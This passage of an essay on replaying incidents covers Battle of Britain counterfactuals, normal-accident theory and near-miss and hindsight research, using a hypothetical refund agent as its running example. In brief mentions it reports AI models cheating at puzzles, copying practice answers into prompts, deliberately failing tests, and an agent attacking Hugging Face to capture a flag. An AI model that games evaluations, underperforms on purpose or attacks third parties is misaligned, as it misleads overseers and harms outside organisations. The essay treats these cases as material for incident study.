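Without the switch to London, the first historian's odds go from even to 10 to 1 against Britain. The third historian's odds fall from about 42 to 1 in Britain's favour to less than 2 to 1. The historians still disagree about Britain's chances, but they should all accept that the switch helped Britain and that an earlier start would have hurt it more. A British defeat here means only that Germany would have attempted an invasion, which would still have faced the Royal Navy, as it did in the Sandhurst game.

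The percentages look more exact than they are. The phase of sustained attacks before the switch to London lasted 14 days, and the second row of the table stretches it to 44. Ten thousand campaigns can't make up for having only 14 real days to draw from. If daily losses vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the total for 44 reshuffled days varies by

√44 × σ ≈ 6.6σ

But the average of 14 recorded days is itself uncertain by σ/√14, and over 44 days that adds up to

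44 × σ/√14 ≈ 11.8σ

So the uncertainty that the bootstrap leaves out is almost twice as large as the uncertainty it shows.

The method also assumes that one day's fighting doesn't affect the next. But the RAF might have changed its tactics if the attacks on its airfields had continued, and the Luftwaffe might have run short of crews. Legion Magazine quotes a reader who objected that Germany was losing aircraft and crews faster than Britain. The objection is partly fair, because the formula for defeat counts only British pilots. Other readers complained that the study had merely confirmed what everyone knew. Niall MacKay, one of its authors, replied that this was the best possible news, because the battle was a test of the method. Agreement with historians is reassuring, but it is a weak test because they had formed their opinions from the same campaign.

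Fagan and colleagues include a deliberately flawed example as a warning. They changed the share of clear days to match a typical year, and the first historian's estimate of Britain's chances rose from 50% to 58%. The weather had differed between the phases of the campaign, so changing the number of clear days also changed the mix of German targets. That probably explains almost all of the rise, but the result looked like an effect of the weather, and nothing in the output revealed the mistake.

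The shop could use a weighted bootstrap on its logs, without rerunning its agent. If ambiguous messages make up 10% of its conversations, it could draw them half as often to estimate how many wrong refunds a clearer web form would avoid. It would have to check that the ambiguous messages didn't come mostly from, say, the weeks after Christmas, when many returns are late. It couldn't test a compulsory date check this way if no logged conversation included one, because a bootstrap can only recombine what has already happened. Replaying the agent would allow it to do something new.

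### What makes a historical "what if" credible

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for counterfactual arguments. The most demanding is often cotenability, which requires that the imagined change be compatible with everything else the argument assumes. Fagan and colleagues used cotenability to criticise their own scenarios. The table applies all six tests to their scenario in which the German air campaign starts three weeks earlier.

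| Test | Question | Early start to the air campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Is it clear what changes and what follows? | Yes. The campaign begins on June 16, and a pilot threshold decides whether Germany invades |
| Cotenability | Could the change and the other assumptions be true together? | Doubtful. The Luftwaffe was still needed in France for most of June |
| Minimal rewriting | Does it leave as much known history as possible in place? | No. Hitler has to favour invasion about a month sooner, and the Luftwaffe has to suffer less in France |
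| Consistency with theory | Does it fit accepted theories? | Hard to judge, because the bootstrap uses no theory of combat |
| Consistency with statistics | Does it fit known statistical patterns? | Partly. The daily losses are real, but come from later in the summer |
| Projectability | Does it imply something that researchers can check elsewhere? | Yes. Other air forces should also do worse when an enemy attacks before they have rebuilt |

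The Luftwaffe lost 1,428 aircraft in the French campaign, about half its operational strength, and another 488 were damaged. An early attack on Britain would therefore have started with a much weaker force than the one that produced the results the program reshuffled. Attacking early had the largest effect of any single change, but it is also one of the least realistic scenarios, and Fagan and colleagues conclude that Germany had no real opportunity to start sooner.

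Having the Luftwaffe continue to attack the airfields in September requires less rewriting of history, because it was already doing so. But German commanders seem to have believed that the RAF had withdrawn north of the Thames, which made London look like the necessary target. To keep them attacking airfields, we would also have to give them better intelligence, which might have changed their other decisions too.

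Applying the tests takes judgment, and people may be stricter with scenarios they dislike. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) found that experts tended to reject close calls that threatened their own view of history.

The tests are also useful for replays. Adding a question mark to the customer's message is a clear change that alters almost nothing else. When engineers calculate Shapley values, they may force the agent to send $140 just after it has refused the refund, which fails the test of cotenability.

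### Players who know the ending

Language models can now play the roles that officers played at Sandhurst. In *WarAgent* (2023), a language model agent represents each country in a historical conflict and can mobilise its forces, form alliances or declare war. The researchers simulated both world wars and the Warring States period in ancient China. Researchers can run such a game hundreds of times with one starting condition changed, which Griffith could not have done with his veterans.

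Running more games reduces the uncertainty about what the model would do, but not about what the original leaders would have done. Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared teams of national security experts with language models simulating the same teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the details of the scenario. Those models are old now, so the size of the difference may have changed. Comparison with human players is still necessary, because a thousand games played by one model could all share the same bias. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* (2026) discusses both the promise and the danger of such experiments.

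Historical games have a further problem because the model has already read about the outcome. Suppose a model plays the head of the Luftwaffe in September 1940. It has probably read many times that bombing London was a mistake, so it may keep attacking the airfields and win more often than the real commander could have, which makes the original decision look foolish. Or it may bomb London because that comes next in every account it has read, which makes history look inevitable. The Sandhurst players also knew the outcome, but the organisers could ask them what they were thinking of.

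*WarAgent* tries to deal with this by disguising the names of the countries. That may not be enough, since a model could recognise 1914 from a murdered heir and two rival alliances. Researchers can get some idea of how much recognition affects the results by running the game with both real and invented names. In a made-up example, if the model bombs London in 60% of games with invented names and 20% with the real ones, the names alone account for 40 percentage points. The full effect of recognition could be larger, because the model may still recognise the war in some games with invented names. A further comparison could change the geography and the order of events while keeping the balance of forces the same.

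Another approach is to use a model trained only on text from before the event. The *‘history’ directory* on gwern.net lists a 2026 announcement by Levine and colleagues of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter "vintage language model from 1930". Training text that really stopped in 1930 would not include the outcome of the Battle of Britain, though it would include accounts of Dogger Bank and Jutland. It would also omit Spitfires, radar and Hitler's rise to power, so researchers would have to explain ten years of history in the prompt without revealing which developments turned out to matter.

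The model involved in an AI incident had normally finished training before the incident, so engineers only have to keep it from learning the outcome during the replay, for instance through a search tool that returns later news.

A successor model may well have read the post-mortem. In a replay of the Hugging Face attack, for example, it might know that the scorer never checked how agents had obtained the flag. It could then submit the flag without attacking Hugging Face, and investigators might credit its better behaviour to better training. To test whether training or knowledge of the post-mortem explains the behaviour, they could replay the incident with a different scorer and a different company, so that the model couldn't tell from what it had read whether an attack was worthwhile.

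## How replay results turn into fatalistic or overconfident lessons

People can draw the wrong lesson from even a well-run replay. Suppose the shop's engineers restore the grinder conversation correctly and 90 of 100 replays end in a refund. One engineer may conclude that agents like this one will always give money away. If the next incident doesn't recur in replay, a manager may decide that the agent is now safe. Anyone who tries enough changes to the instructions will eventually find one that seems to work, even if it doesn't.

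### When a high rate looks like fate

A recurrence rate of 90% applies only to the agent and oversight setting used in the replay. Under a different oversight setting, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and only a replay under that setting can measure it.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case where investigators could easily have been too fatalistic. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and they found it very difficult to stop this by changing the prompt. But most of the cheating disappeared when they had it play against a human. In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to help an older model solve maths problems, and it often just copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the harness made it write down, after every turn, whether it was at risk of doing this.

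Frequent failures also take the fewest replays to study, since about 20 replays of each version are enough to detect a change that halves a 90% failure rate.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more serious case for inevitability in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run them, because they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that there is little time to step in.

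| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

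Perrow also thought that organisations running such systems have contradictory needs. They need people on the spot who can use their own judgment to handle complex interactions, but they also need strict central control to handle tight coupling. He doubted that an organisation could have both.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though he expected them to be rare. His theory gives little support to the engineer with the 90% rate. The exact sequence of events in the accidents that worried Perrow might almost never recur, whereas a refund that recurs in nine replays out of ten is a predictable failure that the shop can look for and fix.

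Suppose a system has 500 dangerous combinations of events that nobody has thought of, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given month. The chance of at least one accident is about 5% in a month and 95% over five years. An investigator who replays the accident will find it was a 1-in-10,000 event and may call it a fluke, although an accident of some kind was very likely. So OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as a rare "confluence" would be little comfort even if it were right. Investigators of complicated incidents should count every serious harm in their replays, including kinds that didn't occur in the original.

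Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but he thought people could make other risky systems, such as chemical plants and air traffic control, safer. One way to do that is to loosen the coupling. For example, the shop could hold every refund for an hour, which would give an employee time to cancel a wrong one.

The main reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, Berkeley researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight operations on US aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents given the danger. Crews train constantly, and several people watch the same operation. The chain of command is strict in routine work, but when something goes wrong, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem.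 Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This suggests that an organisation can combine central control with local judgment after all.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, which had a good safety record. He found a series of dangerous close calls, some during the Cuban missile crisis, and concluded that Perrow's pessimism fitted the evidence better. But none of the close calls led to an accidental nuclear war, so a defender of the other theory can count the same history as a success.

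Andrew Hopkins objected in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, and that his theory covers only a small share of accidents. He later questioned whether the theory explains even Three Mile Island. In 1977 the same kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. This was close to a natural replay, since a different crew made the same mistake in a similar situation. It suggests that part of the cause was persistent and that the industry could have corrected it.

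Replays can test Perrow's warning that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves, though replays can't settle how safe an organisation can become. If the shop has a second model check each refund, employees may stop looking closely at the ones it approves. The engineers would need to compare replays with and without the second model, include the employees in both, and count all wrong payments.

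### When nothing goes wrong

A failure that doesn't recur in replay is easy to dismiss. By the rule of three, n replays without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence, and even that assumes the engineers restored the incident correctly.

Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that the agent has a real fault, one that would show up in 10% of faithful replays. They run 20 replays and all go well. With the fault present, that would happen 12% of the time in a faithful restoration. But say there is also a 30% chance that the restoration lacks whatever triggered the fault, in which case every replay will be clean. The chance of 20 clean replays despite the fault is then

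0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.12 ≈ 0.39

and the probability of a fault falls only from 50% to 28%. Even 2,000 clean replays would not bring it below 23%, because repeating a bad restoration doesn't make it better.

The engineers would learn more by checking that their setup can produce a failure. They could restore another incident that is known to recur, or add a forged approval to the customer's message. If the agent still never pays, something is probably wrong with the replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for a similar control on measurements of replay agreement, to show that the comparison can detect a difference.

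Real runs can also go well by luck. Suppose the agent tries to send a wrong refund while the payment service is down. The log records a failed payment, and nobody investigates. This is a near miss, an event in which chance prevented a failure.

In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got similar ratings to the successful one, and both managers' ratings differed significantly from those of the manager whose mission failed.

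A second set of studies tested whether near misses change what people do. In one, participants operated a simulated Mars rover day by day and had to weigh progress against possible damage to its wheels. The paper's *Electronic Companion* (2008) shows that both groups saw the same data on failures, and only one also saw a final paragraph about earlier near misses. The group that read about the near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

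The near misses made the danger feel smaller, but participants did not necessarily lower their estimate of its probability. Dillon and Tinsley suspect that the feeling comes from quick associations and the estimate comes from applying rules. So a manager can accept the failure rate in a replay report and still act as if the risk were lower.

A run without a failure is evidence of safety, so some drop in perceived risk is reasonable, but the evidence is usually weak. If a manager knows only that an agent failed in two of 50 runs (4%), three more good runs lower the estimated failure rate only to 2 in 53 (3.8%). If one of those three went well only because the payment service was down, the manager should count it as a failure of the agent, which raises the estimate to 3 in 53 (5.7%).

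Later experiments found the same effect with hurricanes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that people mistake good luck for resilience. Participants who read about past near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) showed that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened.

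These experiments mostly asked people about imaginary situations, and behaviour in real ones may be less predictable. On PreventionWeb, Dillon describes earlier research in South Carolina, where many people had evacuated needlessly before Hurricane Bertha. The researchers expected that experience to make residents ignore the warnings about Hurricane Fran, but it played only a minor role in their decisions.

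Organisations can learn from near misses if they notice them. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that US airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after ones without clear warning signs, according to Georgetown McDonough School of Business. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Madsen's study of problems on two decades of unmanned NASA flights, which found that near misses were more likely to be reported when leaders put safety ahead of other goals and stressed the project's importance. An increase in reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean that flights became more dangerous.

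Anthropic drew a hopeful lesson from the internal research model that recognised a real company and stopped, but in later replays the model rarely backed off at that point. The shop can replay its own near misses too. If a payment service outage blocked a wrong refund, the engineers should replay the conversation with the service working and count how often the money goes out. They should also record the original event as an attempted wrong refund, because a manager who reads "no loss" may well not look further.

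### Twenty useless edits

An engineer who wants to explain the grinder refund might try 20 changes to the prompt, one after another. Each time, the engineer compares the refund rate with and without the change and calls the difference significant at the 5% level. This means that a change with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. If all 20 changes are useless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one seems to matter is

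1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

About half of these false findings will be changes that seem to increase refunds, so the chance of finding at least one false remedy is lower.

| Useless edits tested | At least one apparent cause | At least one apparent remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% |

The tests are not quite independent if the engineer compares every edit with the same set of unchanged replays. If those replays happen to include unusually many refunds, several useless edits will look good at once. Sharing the set makes it somewhat less likely that any false finding appears than if the tests were independent, but when one does, others may appear with it and seem to confirm it.

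The number of tests can also grow without anyone noticing. An engineer who checks 20 edits separately for their effects on wrong refunds, skipped date checks and misleading messages has 60 chances to find something. Checking the results too often has a similar effect. If the engineer runs ten equal batches of replays, tests after each batch and stops at the first significant result, a useless edit has about a 19% chance of passing.

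The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 edits, each has to pass at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. The extra replays are manageable for large effects. To detect a fall from 40% to 10%, the engineer would need about 55 replays of each version instead of 30.

The share of false remedies also depends on how the engineer chooses the edits. Suppose 2 of 20 edits really reduce refunds and the tests detect 80% of real effects. Without a correction, the engineer should expect 1.6 real remedies and 0.45 false ones, so about 22% of the apparent remedies are false. If a program generates 100 edits more or less at random and only one works, the engineer should expect 0.8 real remedies and 2.5 false ones, so about three quarters are false. Reading the log first can help the engineer find edits that are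 more likely to work, even if the log can't establish the cause.

#### Fixing the test in advance

The engineers can write down the edits, the definition of failure and the number of replays before they start. If they change the plan later, they should say when and why. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's disclosures show how easily plans change even when researchers try to be strict.

One team tried to reproduce another team's published tables on agents whose histories had been shortened, and had decided beforehand that the tables must match byte for byte. Two of the six did not. For a reason they later found to be mistaken, they relaxed the criterion to accept the same estimates with overlapping intervals. The mismatches came from using an unsupported version of the software that runs the analysis. With a supported version, all six tables matched exactly. If they had stopped at the relaxed criterion,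 they would have accepted the result without finding the fault.

In the 24-state test, the mismatches in 9 and 20 states came from a version in which each state had its own seed. With one seed for all the states, the numbers were 18 and 24. The researchers chose the less dramatic version as the main one only after seeing both results, and they disclosed this. They also dropped a third measurement after discovering that one of its labels mostly tracked how far a run had got rather than what they meant to measure.

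#### Placebo edits

An edit can have a real effect for reasons other than its content. Suppose the engineers add a sentence about the 30-day limit, and refunds fall from 40% to 15%. When they replace it with an equally long sentence about recycled packaging, the refund rate is 25%. Only 10 points of the original 25-point drop seem to depend on what the sentence said. The other 15 may come from inserting any text between the customer's message and the agent's decision.

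An irrelevant edit like this is a placebo, and it has to run under the same conditions as the edit it is compared with. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's REFLECT method inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and reruns the agent at a temperature of 0. Its controls, which insert a placebo or put the repair at the wrong step, ran at 0.2. Any difference between the repair and the controls could therefore be partly due to the difference in temperature.

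Testing several placebos is better than testing one. If ten irrelevant sentences, each tested in 200 replays, produce refund rates between 28% and 52%, the agent is sensitive to wording in general, because chance would rarely produce so wide a spread. An edit that lowers the rate to 30% would then be unremarkable, even though its difference from the unchanged message would be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

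#### Fresh cases

Rerunning the best edit with new seeds guards against lucky draws, but all the replays still use the grinder message, so the edit may work only because of some quirk of that message. The engineers should also test the edit on late refund requests that they didn't use when choosing it, and on requests that the agent should approve.

For example, they could set aside half of their recorded incidents, develop a fix on the other half, and test it once on the cases set aside. If the fix fails and they revise it, they need new cases, because the old ones are no longer fresh. Success on fresh cases shows that the fix works beyond the cases used to develop it, but it may not settle the agent's motive, as in the dispute over the edits that stopped o3 from failing tests on purpose.

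### Outcomes that add up to more than 100%

Engineers often have to estimate what might have happened because they can't replay it, for instance when the model is no longer available or a person made the decision. Listing the possibilities to stay open-minded can make each one seem too likely.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Breaking a possibility into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, reminds people of ways it could come about. In this case the higher figure was closer to the true one, about 92%, but the people who gave separate estimates for natural and unnatural causes also reached a total well above 100%.

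Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied the same effect in experts on world politics. In one experiment, experts estimated how likely a peaceful ending to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had been at different points in the crisis, and how likely all the more violent endings had been. At each point, the two estimates should add up to 100%. Some experts first broke the violent endings into types, such as conventional and nuclear war, or fighting inside and outside the Caribbean. This raised their estimates for the violent endings, and the totals could exceed 100%.

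The exercise made some experts less certain that history had to turn out as it did, which could correct an error in their judgment. But the more effort experts put into imagining alternatives, the greater the risk that they gave too much probability to too many of them.

Other experts had the opposite problem. They resisted unwelcome close calls, as Tetlock had reported of experts in 1998. Tetlock and Lebow found this more often in experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and preferred settled explanations. Someone who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably prevents war, for example, has a reason to doubt that the missile crisis nearly ended in one. Similarly, one investigator of AI incidents may expect models to seek power and another may expect them to be confused, and each can find fault with a replay whose result contradicts their theory. They could reduce this problem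 by agreeing, before the replay, on what result would count against each theory.

Actual replays avoid the arithmetic error because the shares of their outcomes, unlike attributable fractions, have to add up to 100%. If 80 of 200 runs end in a refund, 70 in a refusal and 50 in a handoff to an employee, the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%.

But the way engineers present replays can bring the problem back. A report that prints three vivid transcripts in which the agent refuses will probably make the refusal rate seem higher than 35%. The engineers could choose transcripts at random and show the full count beside them. Where they have to guess, they can separately estimate the chance that the incident would happen and the chance that it wouldn't, and revise both if the total isn't 100%.

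### Does imagining alternatives cure hindsight?

Fischhoff found in the 1970s that telling people about hindsight bias and asking them to resist it does little to reduce it. Asking them to explain how things could have turned out differently works better, at least sometimes.

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested this in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977), with a task much like estimating a recurrence rate. Participants read about experiments, such as injecting a virgin rat with blood from a rat that had just given birth to see whether it would show maternal behaviour. Some learned the result for the first animal, and others imagined it. All then estimated how often that result would recur in further animals, and those who had learned it expected more repeats. The difference shrank when participants also had to explain how the opposite result could have occurred.

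The method has also worked with professionals. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct and then estimated how likely they would have thought each one was without knowing the answer. Knowing it biased them less if they first had to write down a reason for each diagnosis.

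Asking for too many alternatives can increase hindsight bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker used the war between the British and the Gurkhas from Fischhoff's original experiment. They asked some participants to list two ways the war could have ended differently and others to list ten. Listing ten increased the bias. People found it hard to think of so many, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable.

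A convincing alternative can also strengthen hindsight bias when it explains the outcome. Neal Roese and James Olson argued in *Counterfactuals, Causal Attributions, and the Hindsight Bias* (1996) that a thought such as "if he had studied, he would have passed" identifies a cause, and that knowing the cause makes the failure seem more certain in retrospect. Suppose adding a question mark cuts the shop's refunds from 40% of replays to 10%. The engineers may feel that the missing question mark made the original refund inevitable, although 60% of unchanged replays ended without a refund. They should report the refund rate in unchanged replays next to the effect of the edit.

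Replay may have one advantage over these exercises. The agent produces the alternatives, so the engineers don't have to struggle to think of ten. We can't tell from the older experiments whether seeing these alternatives reduces hindsight bias.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether investigators who receive replay results draw better lessons than those who receive only a written account. Karvonen and colleagues came closest when they tested how well a model could predict the effects of edits from a transcript. The model's 73% accuracy leaves room for replay to help, but the reader was a language model, and they did not ask it to choose a remedy or decide whether an incident was bad luck.

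In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could take 20 incidents that they can replay reliably and give some engineers only the post-mortems and others the same post-mortems with replay results. Each engineer would predict the failure rate in new conversations and choose one fix from a list. The researchers would measure the true rates and test the fixes on new cases. Engineers who saw the replays should make more accurate predictions, pick fixes that prevent more failures, and be less confident when they are wrong.

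A third group would need a post-mortem with extra figures irrelevant to the cause, in case any numbers make people think harder. A fourth could receive results from a replay with a known fault, such as an outdated policy page. If the fourth group chose worse fixes than the engineers who read only the post-mortem, the experiment would also measure the harm a faulty replay can do.
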